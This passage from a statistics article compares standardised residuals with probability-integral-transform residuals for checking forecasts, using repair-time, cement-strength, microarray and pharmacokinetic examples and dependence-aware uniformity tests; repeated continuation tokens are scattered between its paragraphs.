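| Uniform | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Two-peaked | 2.3% | 2.3% | under 0.001% |

The log-normal forecast has a longer tail than the exponential one, but its upper-tail rate at the 5% level happens to be correct. The long tail raises the standard deviation, which moves the cut-off further out. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1.5 instead of 1, the rate falls to 2.7%. A skewed forecast therefore doesn't always produce too many flags at the 5% level, and an analyst has to calculate the rate for each shape and cut-off.

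The proof of the first theorem in the paper by Bérubé and colleagues derives the rate given above, but the formula displayed in the theorem is wrong for this rate. It swaps the roles of the forecast and the normal distribution, giving 1 − Φ((F⁻¹(1 − α) − m)/s). For the exponential forecast at the 5% level this equals 2.3%, which suggests that the check flags too few outcomes, when it actually flags 7.1%. The displayed formula gives the nominal level an analyst should choose so that the actual rate is α, and Bérubé and colleagues use it correctly for that purpose later in the paper.

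### Faults that z cannot show

Suppose repair times still follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days, but a second workshop forecasts them with a normal distribution that has mean 10 and standard deviation 10. This forecast is wrong because it gives a 16% chance of a negative repair time. However, its mean and standard deviation are correct, so z has mean 0 and variance 1.

Because the second forecast is normal, r equals z, so the mean and variance of the PIT residuals reveal no more than those of the standardised residuals. The forecast has the wrong shape, so no PIT value falls below 0.16, and values just above 0.16 are about four times as dense as they should be. A histogram or a normal probability plot would show this at once.

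The two workshops state the same mean and standard deviation, so for any set of repairs they get identical values of z. No check that uses z alone can distinguish the correct exponential forecast from the incorrect normal one. An analyst who compares z with the normal curve will reject both forecasts, and one who checks only the mean and variance of z will accept both. The PIT residuals distinguish them because they are standard normal for the exponential forecast and heavily skewed for the normal one.

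A full test of normality doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the outcomes are normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the forecast is an exponential distribution shifted to start at 90, which has the same mean and standard deviation. Then z is exactly standard normal and passes any test of normality at the intended rate. But about 16% of outcomes fall below 90, where the forecast gave zero probability, and each of these has an infinite PIT residual.

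Standardised residuals can also fail to flag an individual outcome that is impossible under the forecast. If a forecast is uniform between 0 and 10 and the outcome is 10.5, z is 1.91, which is inside the usual limits.

### How often each residual detects a wrong forecast

A check that raises more false alarms may also catch more real faults. Bérubé and colleagues work out the trade-off for the upper tail. Let G be the true distribution of the outcome and F the forecast. The two residuals flag the outcome with these probabilities:

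- z: 1 − G(m + s Φ⁻¹(1 − α));
- r: 1 − G(F⁻¹(1 − α)).

The residuals z and r differ only in their cut-offs. The one with the lower cut-off flags more outcomes, whether the forecast is right or wrong. If z appears more powerful than r, that is because its false-alarm rate is higher than the analyst intended.

For example, suppose the workshop forecasts a mean of 10 days but repairs really take 20 days on average, again with an exponential distribution. At the nominal 5% level, z flags repairs longer than 26.4 days and r flags those longer than 30.0 days, giving detection rates of 26.6% and 22.4%. The apparent advantage of z disappears if the analyst allows r the same false-alarm rate of 7.1%, because both then have a cut-off of 26.4 days.

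In the lower tail, z has no power. If repairs really take one day on average, r falls below −1.64 in 40% of cases, while z never does.

Bérubé and colleagues tested these results in simulations where each outcome was a proportion drawn from a beta distribution. One parameter of the distribution was fixed at 3, and the other, a, depended on a predictor. They then fitted a Bayesian model of the same form. In the first set of simulations, this model was correct. In the second, it omitted a yes-or-no variable that divided a by about 150 for half the cases. The table gives the share of outcomes that each residual flagged in the upper tail at a nominal 5% level, over 1,000 repetitions with datasets of 150 to 250 cases.

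| | z | r | z with a corrected cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model correct | 7.3–7.4% | 4.9–5.0% | 5.0% |
| Variable missing | 10.2–10.3% | 31.6–32.4% | 31.9–32.6% |

The false-alarm rate agrees with the formula. A case with an average value of the predictor has a = 1, a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.194. The normal cut-off is 0.569, and the chance of exceeding it is (1 − 0.569)³, or 8.0%. Averaging over the other values of the predictor lowers this to about 7.4%.

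Although z raised more false alarms, it caught fewer faults because the fitted forecasts had a different shape in the second set. Half the outcomes were crowded near zero and the model had no variable to explain why, so it used the same strongly skewed distributions for both groups. In such a distribution the 95th percentile can lie close to the mean. Bérubé and colleagues calculated a correction that corresponds to a cut-off of only about z = 0.2, so outcomes between 0.2 and 1.64 standard deviations above the mean were extreme under the forecast but looked ordinary on the z scale.

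The missing variable had a huge effect in this simulation, so the threefold difference in detection does not show how much an analyst will usually gain. The detection rates are for single outcomes, so they hardly change between 150 and 250 cases. A test that combined all the residuals in a dataset would detect such a large fault far more often.

### Keeping z and moving the cut-off

The last column of the table shows an alternative to PIT residuals. The analyst keeps z but replaces the normal cut-off with

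c = (F⁻¹(1 − α) − m)/s,

which is the forecast's own quantile in standardised units. For an exponential forecast at the 5% level, c is 2.00 instead of 1.64. Bérubé and colleagues prove that for a check of one tail this version has exactly the same power as r. The reason is simple: both now flag an outcome if and only if it lies above F⁻¹(1 − α).

A two-sided check with a single cut-off for |z| is not exactly equivalent to one on the PIT residual. For the exponential forecast, a cut-off of 2.00 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, but all the flags are for long repairs. The PIT check allows 2.5% in each tail. To match it on the z scale, an analyst has to use two different limits and flag z below −0.97 or above 2.69.

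The correction requires the full predictive distribution, and anyone who has that can compute r directly. The cut-off also changes with α and with the shape of the forecast. Exponential forecasts all share the same cut-off whatever their mean, but the beta forecasts in the simulation each needed their own, so the limits on a plot of z against a predictor would vary from point to point. Bérubé and colleagues recommend r because it makes these adjustments automatically. The corrected version is mainly useful when a report or piece of software already uses z and its readers want to keep that scale.

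### Protein measurements and a contraceptive survey

Bérubé and colleagues also compared the residuals on simulated protein microarrays. A microarray is a glass slide with thousands of spots, each of which lights up according to how much of a particular protein the sample contains. A scanner measures the light from each spot and from its background. They simulated 10,000 spots and fitted a Bayesian model in which the true signals varied from spot to spot and the scanner's errors were log-normal.

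When Bérubé and colleagues generated the data from the same kind of model, r followed the standard normal distribution closely, but z departed from it in a way that would have caused too many false alarms. They then gave every spot the same true signal and background, so that the model allowed for variation that the data did not contain. The predictive distributions were now too wide, so the residuals r bunched much more tightly than a standard normal, with their centre slightly below zero. These comparisons rest on plots, not error rates. They also used the same data to fit and check the model, although they judge that this made a negligible difference with 10,000 spots.

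The other example uses real data from a 2014 Kenyan survey of contraceptive use among 3,479 women. The model predicted each woman's chance of using contraception from characteristics such as her age and education, and from an effect for her area. To check the model, the researchers compared the rate in each area with what the model predicted for an area drawn at random from the population. They did not use the effect already estimated for each area, because that effect had been fitted to the same data they were checking.

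Both kinds of residual had a variance above 1, and z had the larger spread. The histogram of z was close to a normal curve, but that of r had two peaks. Bérubé and colleagues suggest that the model might be missing a yes-or-no variable. They treat this as a problem that shows up in r but not in z.

That is possible, but the evidence is weak. The researchers looked for a variable that would remove the two peaks and found none. Their 30% sample also left only about nine women per area, so in a typical area the proportion using contraception could take only about ten values. Residuals for such small counts can clump even when the model is right, and the half-jump correction doesn't prevent this.

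The full survey could help to settle the matter. It has about 30 women per area, so random variation within each area is smaller, and two distinct groups of areas, if they exist, should stand further apart. Both r and z should then show two peaks, since they are almost equal there. However, Bérubé and colleagues present histograms only for the subsample. It would also help to simulate many surveys of the same size from the fitted model and count how often r has two peaks by chance.

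### Evidence from models of drug concentration

Researchers who model drug concentrations ran into the same problem independently. Their models describe how the concentration of a drug in the blood rises and falls after a dose, and how quantities such as the rate at which the body clears the drug vary between patients. *A New Exact Test for the Evaluation of Population Pharmacokinetic and/or Pharmacodynamic* (Laffont and Concordet, 2011) explains why we should not expect the residuals to be normal. Concentration is a nonlinear function of these quantities, so it is not normally distributed even if they are.

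The field's version of z is the weighted residual. It subtracts the predicted mean from a patient's measurements and divides by a matrix version of the standard deviation, which also removes the correlation between those measurements. Laffont and Concordet note that if the model is right and the calculation exact, weighted residuals have mean 0 and variance 1, but the shape of their distribution is unknown. The calculation often isn't exact. NONMEM, the field's standard software, traditionally computed the mean and variance from a linear approximation of the model.

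Brendel, Comets and colleagues (2006), in *Metrics for external model evaluation with an application to the population pharmacokinetics*, proposed an alternative that they later named the normalised prediction distribution error, or NPDE. It takes three steps:

1. Simulate many datasets from the model, and use them to estimate the mean and the covariance matrix of each patient's measurements.
2. Use these to remove the correlation from both the real and the simulated measurements.
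3. Find the percentile of each real value among the simulated ones, and apply Φ⁻¹.

For a patient with only one measurement, the NPDE is the PIT residual of that measurement, because subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation doesn't change a percentile. With several measurements, the NPDE is the PIT residual of the weighted residual.

They tried the method on a model of gliclazide, a diabetes drug, which they had fitted to data from 209 patients. They simulated two new datasets, each with 12 people and 16 blood samples per person. The first came from the fitted model. For the second, they doubled the fraction of the drug that reaches the bloodstream, so the fitted model was wrong for that dataset. They computed the NPDE and two kinds of weighted residual, one based on the linear approximation and one that took the mean and variance from 1,000 simulations.

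| | Model correct: mean | Model correct: variance | Model correct: normality test | Model wrong: mean | Model wrong: variance | Model wrong: normality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted residual, linear approximation | 0.02 | 1.15 | Rejected | 0.73 | 4.50 | Rejected |
| Weighted residual, simulated mean and variance | 0.04 | 1.08 | Rejected | 0.58 | 3.63 | Rejected |
| NPDE | 0.02 | 0.84 | Passed | 1.35 | 1.68 | Passed |

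With the correct model, no mean differed significantly from 0 and no variance from 1, yet both weighted residuals failed the normality test. This was a false alarm. The linear approximation can't be the whole explanation, because the residuals in the middle row failed even though they used a simulated mean and variance. With the wrong model, the means and variances revealed the fault for all three residuals. The NPDE still passed the normality test, because the fault had shifted and widened their distribution without making it detectably non-normal, so testing them only for normality would have missed it.

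A single dataset of each kind can't establish an error rate, so Brendel, Comets and colleagues followed up with larger simulations. In a 2007 conference abstract, *Normalized Prediction Distribution Error for the Evaluation of Nonlinear Mixed-Models*, they describe simulating 1,000 datasets from a correct model, using the design of a large clinical trial. They compared the residuals in each dataset with the standard normal using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5% for the NPDE. They call the rate for weighted residuals based on the linear approximation "high" but give no figure.

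*Evaluation of different tests based on observations for external model evaluation* reached the same conclusion with 500 simulated datasets and a combined test of mean, variance and normality. It found that percentiles also raised the false-alarm rate when they were computed without first removing the correlation between a patient's measurements. If one person clears the drug slowly, most of that person's 16 measurements will be high, so 192 measurements from 12 people provide much less evidence than the 192 independent outcomes the test assumes. Converting outcomes to percentiles corrects for the shape of the forecast but not for this dependence.

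Comets and Mentré (2021) review twenty years of this work in *Developing Tools to Evaluate Non-linear Mixed Effect Models*. They developed the NPDE, so their assessment is not neutral, but they report a result in favour of weighted residuals. A later version, the conditional weighted residual, approximates the mean and variance better and produces plots similar to those of the NPDE, although its exact distribution is known only for linear models. Much of the bad reputation of weighted residuals may therefore come from the crude approximation in the older software, and the shape of the predictive distribution accounts for an unknown share of the rest.

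Laffont and Concordet point out that the NPDE's decorrelation step makes measurements independent only if they are normally distributed, which these are not. Each NPDE value is standard normal when the model is right, but the values for one patient can still depend on each other, which can distort a test that pools them. In their simulations, neither the NPDE nor the weighted residuals kept the intended false-alarm rate across all the models and designs.

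Laffont and Concordet's own test forms 100 random weighted combinations of each patient's weighted residuals and pools the results over patients. It then compares their distribution with those from the same calculation on 5,000 datasets simulated from the model. In effect, the test keeps z but replaces the normal curve with a reference distribution that has the right shape and dependence. This applies the idea behind Bérubé and colleagues' corrected cut-off to a whole dataset.

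### When z is good enough

If the predictive distribution is normal, z and r are equal. A normal model can still produce a non-normal predictive distribution, because estimating its parameters from few observations leads to a Student t forecast, which has heavier tails.

If the predictive distribution is only close to normal, whether z is adequate depends on how far into the tails the analyst wants to check. Averages are the most common case. Suppose the workshop forecasts the average time of several independent repairs, where each repair time is exponentially distributed, and states the correct distribution for that average. The table shows how the false-alarm rates of z improve as the number of repairs grows.

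| Repairs in the average | z above 1.64 (should be 5%) | z below −1.64 (should be 5%) | z above 3 (should be 0.13%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 0% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 5.9% | 3.7% | 0.42% |
| 100 | 5.5% | 4.4% | 0.28% |

With 30 repairs, z is adequate for a rough check at the 5% level. But even with 100, values above 3 are twice as common as under a normal distribution. Screening thousands of outcomes for rare extremes requires a much closer match to the normal distribution than glancing at a residual plot does.

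The standardised residual z behaves similarly in count models, where it is called the Pearson residual. Feng and colleagues note that its distribution approaches a normal distribution only when the mean count is fairly large. For a Poisson forecast with mean 1, the nominal 5% upper tail contains 8.0% of outcomes and the lower tail contains none. With mean 100, the upper tail contains about 5.2%.

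When a forecaster publishes only a mean and a standard deviation, the analyst can compute z but not r, which requires the full distribution. If both published values are correct, the probability that z reaches a positive value k is at most 1/(1 + k²) for any shape of distribution, by Cantelli's inequality. For k = 3 this limit is 10%, compared with 0.13% for a normal distribution. To keep false alarms below 5% for every shape, the analyst would have to raise the upper-tail cut-off to 4.36. A cut-off this high misses many faults, so it is usually better to ask the forecaster for a few quantiles.

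The standardised residual is also the better choice for checking only whether the stated means and standard deviations are right. If they are, z should average 0 and z² should average 1, whatever the shape of the forecast. The residual r responds to every kind of fault. The forecast that started at 90 had the correct mean and standard deviation, but its infinite residuals would make the variance of r infinite.

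A margin of error for the variance of the standardised residuals, z, can be wrong if it is calculated from the normal distribution. For exponential forecasts, the standard deviation of z² is 2.83, twice the value of 1.41 for normal ones. In a large sample, a standard variance test that assumes normality therefore rejects a correct exponential forecast about 33% of the time instead of 5%. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this rate. With many independent forecasts, the analyst can avoid the problem by estimating the margin of error from the observed spread of the z² values.

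Finally, z is a useful supplement when the forecast consists of a few simulated draws, because all outcomes above the largest draw get the same rank-based r. The analyst can't infer from z how improbable each of these outcomes was, but can use it to decide which one to investigate first.

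## Forecasts whose parameters were estimated

When forecasters estimate a normal model from few observations and allow for the uncertainty in the estimates, their forecast is a Student t distribution, so z no longer follows a normal distribution. Estimation also makes the PIT values of different outcomes dependent, which can make standard tests reject too often or too rarely.

### Six observations and a Student t forecast

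Suppose a factory has measured the strength of six batches of cement and wants to forecast the strength of the seventh. Batch strengths are independent and normally distributed, but the factory doesn't know their mean μ or standard deviation σ. The six measurements have mean 100 and standard deviation 10, calculated with divisor n − 1 = 5.

The plug-in forecast treats these estimates as exact. It is a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and its 95% interval runs from 80.4 to 119.6. If the factory repeated the whole exercise many times, with six new batches each time, such intervals would contain the seventh batch only 87% of the time. With the divisor 6, which maximum likelihood uses, the figure falls to 84%. (Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter values that make the data most probable.)

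The interval is too narrow for two reasons. The sample mean differs from μ, which raises the variance of the forecast error from σ² to σ²(1 + 1/6). The interval also loses more coverage when the sample standard deviation is too small than it gains when the sample standard deviation is too large.

The full predictive distribution allows for both errors. Write ȳ and s for the mean and standard deviation of the n past observations. The ratio

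t = (y − ȳ)/(s√(1 + 1/n))

follows a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, whatever μ and σ are. Like the normal, it is symmetric and bell-shaped. The factory's forecast is therefore a Student t with 5 degrees of freedom, centred at 100 and stretched by 10√(7/6) = 10.8. Its 95% interval runs from 72.2 to 127.8, which is 42% wider than the plug-in interval. Because t really does follow the stated distribution, its PIT value is exactly uniform over repeated samples, and r is exactly standard normal.

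If the seventh batch has strength 125, the plug-in forecast gives r = z = 2.5 and a chance of about 1 in 160 for a batch at least that strong. The full predictive distribution gives r = 1.82 and a chance of about 1 in 29.

The standardised residual z of the full predictive distribution uses that distribution's standard deviation, 13.9. For a strength of 125, z is 1.79, close to r, but for a strength of 141.8, z is 3 and r is only 2.52. If the forecast method is right, z exceeds 3 in size in 1.2% of cases, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution. The difference is much smaller at the usual cut-off of 1.96, which flags 5.2% of outcomes, compared with 5% for a normal distribution.

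The plug-in forecast improves with more data, but more slowly in the tails:

| Past observations | New outcomes inside the plug-in 95% interval | Plug-in residuals beyond ±3 (should be 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 87.1% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 92.9% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 0.5% |

The shortfall in coverage shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, the rate that *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) gives for plug-in forecasts of continuous outcomes. With n = 50 observations, the shortfall is under one percentage point, but residuals beyond ±3 are still 1.7 times as common as they should be.

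Studies of extreme weather depend on this part of the distribution. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, simulated 50 years of annual maxima from a generalised extreme value distribution, a standard model for such data. They fitted the same model by maximum likelihood and calculated the level that should be exceeded once in 200 years under the fitted model. New values exceeded that level more than twice as often as the fitted model predicted. For a normal distribution fitted in the same way, the factor is about 1.5. The extreme value model has a third parameter, which controls the shape of the tail and is hard to estimate.

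### Where the full predictive distribution comes from

A Bayesian forecaster gets the same Student t by averaging normal forecasts over the posterior distribution of μ and σ. The average has heavy tails because it mixes narrow and wide normal distributions. The match is exact only when the prior is proportional to 1/σ. Sweeting and Jewson (2026) explain in *The predictive discrepancy* that this prior gives exact calibration over repeated samples for every location-scale model, one whose parameters only shift and stretch a fixed shape.

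Other models may have no such prior. One example is a normal distribution whose mean and variance are the same unknown number. For this model, Sweeting and Jewson derive approximate limits on the error in any stated tail probability. With 50 observations, the limit is about half a percentage point for Jeffreys' prior, a common default, but 8.5 points for another prior that earlier researchers considered. Including parameter uncertainty therefore does not guarantee that a Bayesian forecast is calibrated.

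Forecasters can also correct the plug-in interval without a prior. They work out how often the interval actually contains the outcome, then adjust the nominal level to compensate. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* credits this idea to Cox in 1975. In the cement example, a plug-in interval with a nominal level of 99.45% has true coverage of 95%.

The problem is common in weather forecasting too. *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration* (2015) considers a linear regression that turns the mean of an ensemble, a set of simulated forecasts, into a normal forecast. When the intercept, slope and error variance are estimated from n past cases, the full predictive distribution is a Student t with n − 2 degrees of freedom. It widens as the new ensemble mean moves away from those in the past data.

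### One fitted model, many outcomes

The PIT values in the cement example are uniform only if each one comes from a new set of six batches and a new seventh batch. Jewson and colleagues likewise judge a method by the true probability of exceeding a forecast level, averaged over many simulated datasets, because for any one dataset that probability depends on the unknown parameters.

If a factory instead fits its model once and checks 1,000 later batches, every forecast contains the same estimation error. Suppose the true mean is 96 and the true standard deviation is 12, which are plausible given the six measurements. About 97% of later batches then fall inside the Student t forecast's 95% interval, but 63% fall below its median. The PIT values are clearly not uniform, even though the factory used the best available method.

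Even a small error shared by all the forecasts can make a test reject too often when there are many outcomes. Suppose the factory knows σ and estimates only the mean, from 100 batches. Its full predictive distribution is normal with variance σ²(1 + 1/100), and each PIT residual is exactly standard normal over repeated samples. But any two residuals have a correlation of 1/101, because both contain the error in the estimated mean. A 5% test for a zero mean that treats the residuals as independent therefore rejects this forecast 8% of the time with 25 new batches, 16% with 100 and 55% with 1,000.

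Those extra rejections are false alarms if the analyst wants to know whether the forecasting method is sound. But if the factory will keep using this one fitted model, they point to a real fault in it.

In *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, Pion and Vazquez (2025) define calibration for a single fitted model. A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from its values at a few points and gives a normal distribution for its value anywhere else. Pion and Vazquez treat the function and the data as fixed, draw new input points at random, and call the model calibrated if the PIT values at those points are uniform. They choose this definition because it is testable. A forecast can't be refuted at a single point, because the function has only one value there and a normal distribution gives every value some probability density.

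In one example, a Gaussian process was fitted to 150 points of a standard test function and checked on 1,500 others. With parameters chosen by maximum likelihood, its predictions were accurate but its predictive distributions were poorly calibrated. A model can therefore have small errors and still give a poor estimate of how large they are likely to be.

### Checking a model on the data it was fitted to

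Analysts often have no new outcomes, so they check the model on the data they used to fit it, which can be badly misleading when there are few observations. In the cement example, the plug-in residual of each of the six original batches, (y − ȳ)/s, cannot exceed 5/√6 = 2.04 in size, because an extreme batch moves the mean towards itself and inflates s. On average, the plug-in 95% interval contains 99.8% of the batches used to fit it but only 87% of new ones, so the check makes the forecast look too wide when it is too narrow.

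Replacing the plug-in forecast with the Student t doesn't help, because the PIT values of the six original batches must then all lie between 0.059 and 0.941. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, describe this as double use of the data. The fit pulls each predictive distribution towards the observation it is later compared with, so the PIT value moves towards one half.

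A Gaussian process fitted to noise-free data is the extreme case. Pion and Vazquez point out that its predictive distribution at each data point puts all its probability on the observed value. Prediction intervals at every level therefore contain the observed value, however bad the model is elsewhere.

Using the same data to estimate the parameters and check the forecasts matters less when data are plentiful. Dunn and Smyth consider it reasonable to ignore estimation error when there is good information about the parameters, but not in a designed experiment with nearly as many parameters as observations.

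With a held-out set, the analyst fits the model to part of the data and checks it on the rest. This avoids using the same data for both, but it leaves less data for fitting, and the forecasts for all the held-out outcomes share the same estimation error, as in the example with 100 batches.

The analyst can also forecast forward in time, predicting each outcome from a model fitted only to earlier ones and refitting as new data arrive. For the normal model with its Student t forecasts, the PIT values are then exactly independent as well as uniform. The parameter estimates still contain error, but each forecast accounts for that uncertainty. However, the early forecasts rely on very few observations, and if the data have no natural order, the residuals depend on the order the analyst chooses.

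Dunn and Smyth suggest a related method for regression, which uses the distribution of each outcome given the earlier outcomes and the estimated coefficients. The resulting residuals are independent, but there are fewer of them than observations, because the estimated coefficients and the earlier outcomes together determine the last few outcomes. Dunn and Smyth add that the method is harder to apply outside normal models.

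To compute leave-one-out PIT values, the analyst fits the model to all observations except one, finds the omitted observation's percentile in the fitted model's predictive distribution, and repeats this for each observation. This gives every observation a PIT value while using nearly all the data in each fit.

Refitting a large Bayesian model hundreds of times would be slow, so Tesso and Vehtari start from draws of the parameters given all the data and reweight them to approximate the posterior without the left-out observation. Draws that make that observation more probable get less weight. They use Pareto smoothed importance sampling, which stabilises the largest weights and provides a diagnostic for when the approximation is unreliable.

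### Why leave-one-out PIT values are dependent

Leaving an observation out removes it from its own forecast, but it still affects all the other forecasts. Suppose again that the factory knows σ and estimates only the mean, now using leave-one-out residuals for its 100 batches. If one batch is unusually strong, it raises the mean used to forecast each of the other 99 and so lowers their residuals. Any two residuals have a correlation of −1/99.

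That is tiny, but it has a large effect over all the pairs. Each residual is proportional to the difference between a batch and the overall mean, so the 100 residuals always add up to zero. A test of whether their average is zero can therefore never reject, which means its false-alarm rate is 0% instead of 5% and it has no power to find a fault.

More generally, Tesso and Vehtari show that the dependence lies in as many directions as the model has parameters. A model with p parameters can adjust to n observations in p ways, so the PIT values vary almost independently only in the other n − p directions. The more parameters there are relative to observations, the more random variation fitting removes, which leaves the PIT values more evenly spread than independent uniform values would be. Standard uniformity tests assume the larger variation of independent values, so they reject too rarely.

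The relevant count is the effective number of parameters. A hierarchical model estimates separate effects for many groups but pulls them towards a common value, so 50 group effects may give it much less freedom than 50 unrelated parameters would.

The paper's covariance formula covers only the estimation error that all the forecasts share, so it doesn't by itself explain why tests reject too rarely. In the cement example this shared part is positive, which would make tests reject too often. The formula leaves out the covariance between each outcome and the estimate, whose contribution has the opposite sign and is twice as large. Adding the two parts gives the negative correlation.

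Tesso and Vehtari conclude that the dependence between residuals vanishes as the data grow. This is true for each pair of residuals, but the effect on a test that combines all of them may not vanish. In the cement example, the correlation between two residuals tends to zero, yet the average of all the residuals is exactly zero even with a million batches.

### Tests that allow for the dependence

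Tesso and Vehtari propose three tests, each of which turns the n PIT values into n p-values and combines them into a single test result.

- POT-C sorts the PIT values. The i-th smallest of n independent uniform values follows a beta distribution with parameters i and n + 1 − i, so the analyst can calculate how unusual each sorted value is.
- PRIT-C counts how many PIT values fall at or below each of a series of thresholds, and compares each count with a binomial distribution. It suits PIT values that are ranks among simulated draws.
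- PIET-C gives each PIT value u the p-value 2 × min(u, 1 − u). This is the chance of a PIT residual at least as far from zero as the one observed. (The paper defines it through a reference distribution of the analyst's choice, but that choice cancels out.)

All three tests combine the p-values by converting each p-value p to tan((0.5 − p)π) and averaging the results. If p is uniform, the converted value follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that a few extreme values dominate the average. Correlation among the p-values therefore has little effect on the chance of a very large average, so the analyst can compare the average with a standard Cauchy distribution. The 5% cut-off is 6.31. Among 100 p-values, one of 0.0005 adds 6.37 to the average, which is enough for a rejection unless the others bring the average below the cut-off.

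To measure false alarms, Tesso and Vehtari simulated normal data from 50 groups, with a smooth curve relating the outcome to a predictor. They fitted a model that could reproduce this pattern and varied the number of basis functions, the building blocks that determine how flexible its curve is, repeating each setting 5,000 times. The table compares four of their six settings using two standard tests that assume independence, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Anderson–Darling. The target false-alarm rate is 5%.

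| Basis functions | Observations | PIET-C | POT-C | PRIT-C | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Anderson–Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 500 | 4.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 500 | 5.0% | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| 12 | 250 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 12 | 750 | 5.2% | 6.8% | 4.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |

Only PIET-C's rejection rate stayed near the target throughout. Its p-values depend on each PIT value being uniform on its own, which is nearly true of leave-one-out values, and the Cauchy step handles the correlation. POT-C and PRIT-C use distributions that hold for independent values, so they rejected too rarely when the model was flexible or the data were few. The Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the tails, recovered with more data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's rejection rate never rose above 0.2%, even with 750 observations, which supports the point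 that large samples don't always remove the effect.

A low false-alarm rate would be harmless if the test still found real faults. Tesso and Vehtari checked whether it did by fitting a normal model to non-normal data, using 50 groups of five observations. When the data had heavy tails, PIET-C was much more powerful than the alternatives. POT-C and PIET-C both clearly beat the two standard tests, and the new tests also had an advantage with skewed data.

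The power of the new tests fell to zero when the tails were lighter than the normal distribution's. For PIET-C, this follows from the test's construction, because light tails leave too few PIT values near 0 and 1, and the individual p-values are then too large to trigger a rejection. PIET-C is therefore unreliable for detecting forecasts that are too wide. Tesso and Vehtari recommend POT-C as the default and PIET-C specifically for outliers and tail faults.

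### Using a single draw of the parameters

In 2007, Johnson proposed a method that avoids most of the dependence without leaving out any data. The analyst draws one set of parameter values at random from the posterior and uses it to compute the PIT value of every observation. The random draw restores the variation that fitting removed. In the cement example with known σ and a flat prior for the mean, fitting gives the residuals a covariance of −1/n, and the shared error in the drawn mean adds +1/n. These cancel, and the residuals are exactly independent and standard normal.

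In the simulations by Tesso and Vehtari, this method had false-alarm rates between 4.4% and 6.0%. Its weakness is that the result can change from one draw to another. A newer method, uniform parametrization checks, repeats the test for many draws and combines the p-values with the Cauchy formula. It rejected correct models too often, in 6.3% to 10.7% of cases, depending on the setting and the uniformity test.

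The single-draw method works best when random variation in the outcomes matters more than uncertainty about the parameters. Tesso and Vehtari tested such a case, based on a clinical trial of a treatment for cannabis dependence with 385 observations from 128 participants. The repeated-draw method, and often the single-draw method, detected faults better than PIET-C but slightly less well than POT-C.

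They suggest starting with the single-draw method because it takes little computing time, and moving on to leave-one-out PIT values only if the model passes. But this gives the analyst several chances to reject a correct model, so the overall false-alarm rate will be higher than that of any one test.

### Testing the forecast as issued

Rossi and Sekhposyan (2016), in *Alternative Tests for Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities*, deal with estimation error by changing the hypothesis being tested. In their setting, a forecaster refits a model to the latest R outcomes before each forecast. Earlier tests, such as those by Corradi and Swanson, check whether the model would be right if its parameters took the values that the estimates approach with unlimited data. Those tests have to correct for estimation error, and Rossi and Sekhposyan note that ignoring it distorts the false-alarm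 rate even in large samples.

Their own null hypothesis is that each forecast, with its estimated parameters, equals the true distribution of the outcome given everything known at the time. Estimation error is part of what they are testing, so the tests need no correction for it. For one-step-ahead forecasts, the analyst can therefore use critical values for independent uniform data. The tests measure either the largest gap or the average squared gap between the observed distribution of PIT values and the uniform distribution.

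This also makes it possible to test forecasters who don't reveal their models. Panellists in economic surveys often combine several models with their own judgement, so an outsider can't correct for the error in their estimates.

A correct forecast in this sense is different from a correct model. The factory's model is correct because strength is normal, but neither of its forecasts equals the true distribution, so the null hypothesis is false for both. A wrong model can also give a correct forecast every time, as in one of Rossi and Sekhposyan's examples. The forecaster uses the average of the last R outcomes as the mean of the next one. The outcome actually depends on its previous value and on a second term that always makes the true mean equal the forecaster's average.

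The second case is contrived, but Rossi and Sekhposyan used the same method to simulate false alarms, generating data whose mean or variance followed the forecaster's own estimates. In their baseline case, with windows of 25 to 200 observations and 25 to 1,000 forecasts, the tests rejected between 4.1% and 6.0% of the time at a nominal 5%. For forecasts two steps ahead, where PIT values are correlated, the rejection rate was at most 13.5%.

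These figures confirm the critical values for forecasts that are exactly right. They don't show how often the tests would reject forecasts from the correct model when its parameters must be estimated. If those are plug-in forecasts estimated from a window of fixed length, the tests will reject them once enough outcomes accumulate, because the forecasts are too narrow.

This can take hundreds of outcomes. In another simulation by Rossi and Sekhposyan, the forecasts were normal distributions with standard deviation 1, but the errors followed a Student t with 5 degrees of freedom. With 960 forecasts, the test based on the largest gap detected this 49% of the time. The factory's plug-in forecasts have a larger fault, since their residuals are 1.08 times a Student t variable with 5 degrees of freedom. That factor raises the largest gap between the true distribution of the PIT values and the uniform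 one from 3.0 to 4.5 percentage points. With a thousand independent sets of six batches, the test rejects when the observed gap exceeds 4.2 points, so it would detect this fault more than nine times in ten. Counting the outcomes that fell inside those intervals would reveal the fault much sooner.

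## Reading the plots and correcting the forecast

A test can reject a forecast without showing what is wrong with it. Plots of u and r can show whether forecasts are biased, too narrow or wrong in shape, which suggests how to correct the next one.

### The PIT histogram

One formula explains the common shapes. Suppose outcomes are normal with mean b and variance 1, while the forecast is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Because the forecast is normal, r is y/σ, which is normal with mean b/σ and standard deviation 1/σ. A positive b means the forecasts are too low, and a σ below 1 means they are too narrow. The table shows the expected number of PIT values, out of 100, in selected bars of a ten-bar histogram.

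| Forecast | b | σ | Mean of r | Standard deviation of r | Lowest bar | Each middle bar | Highest bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
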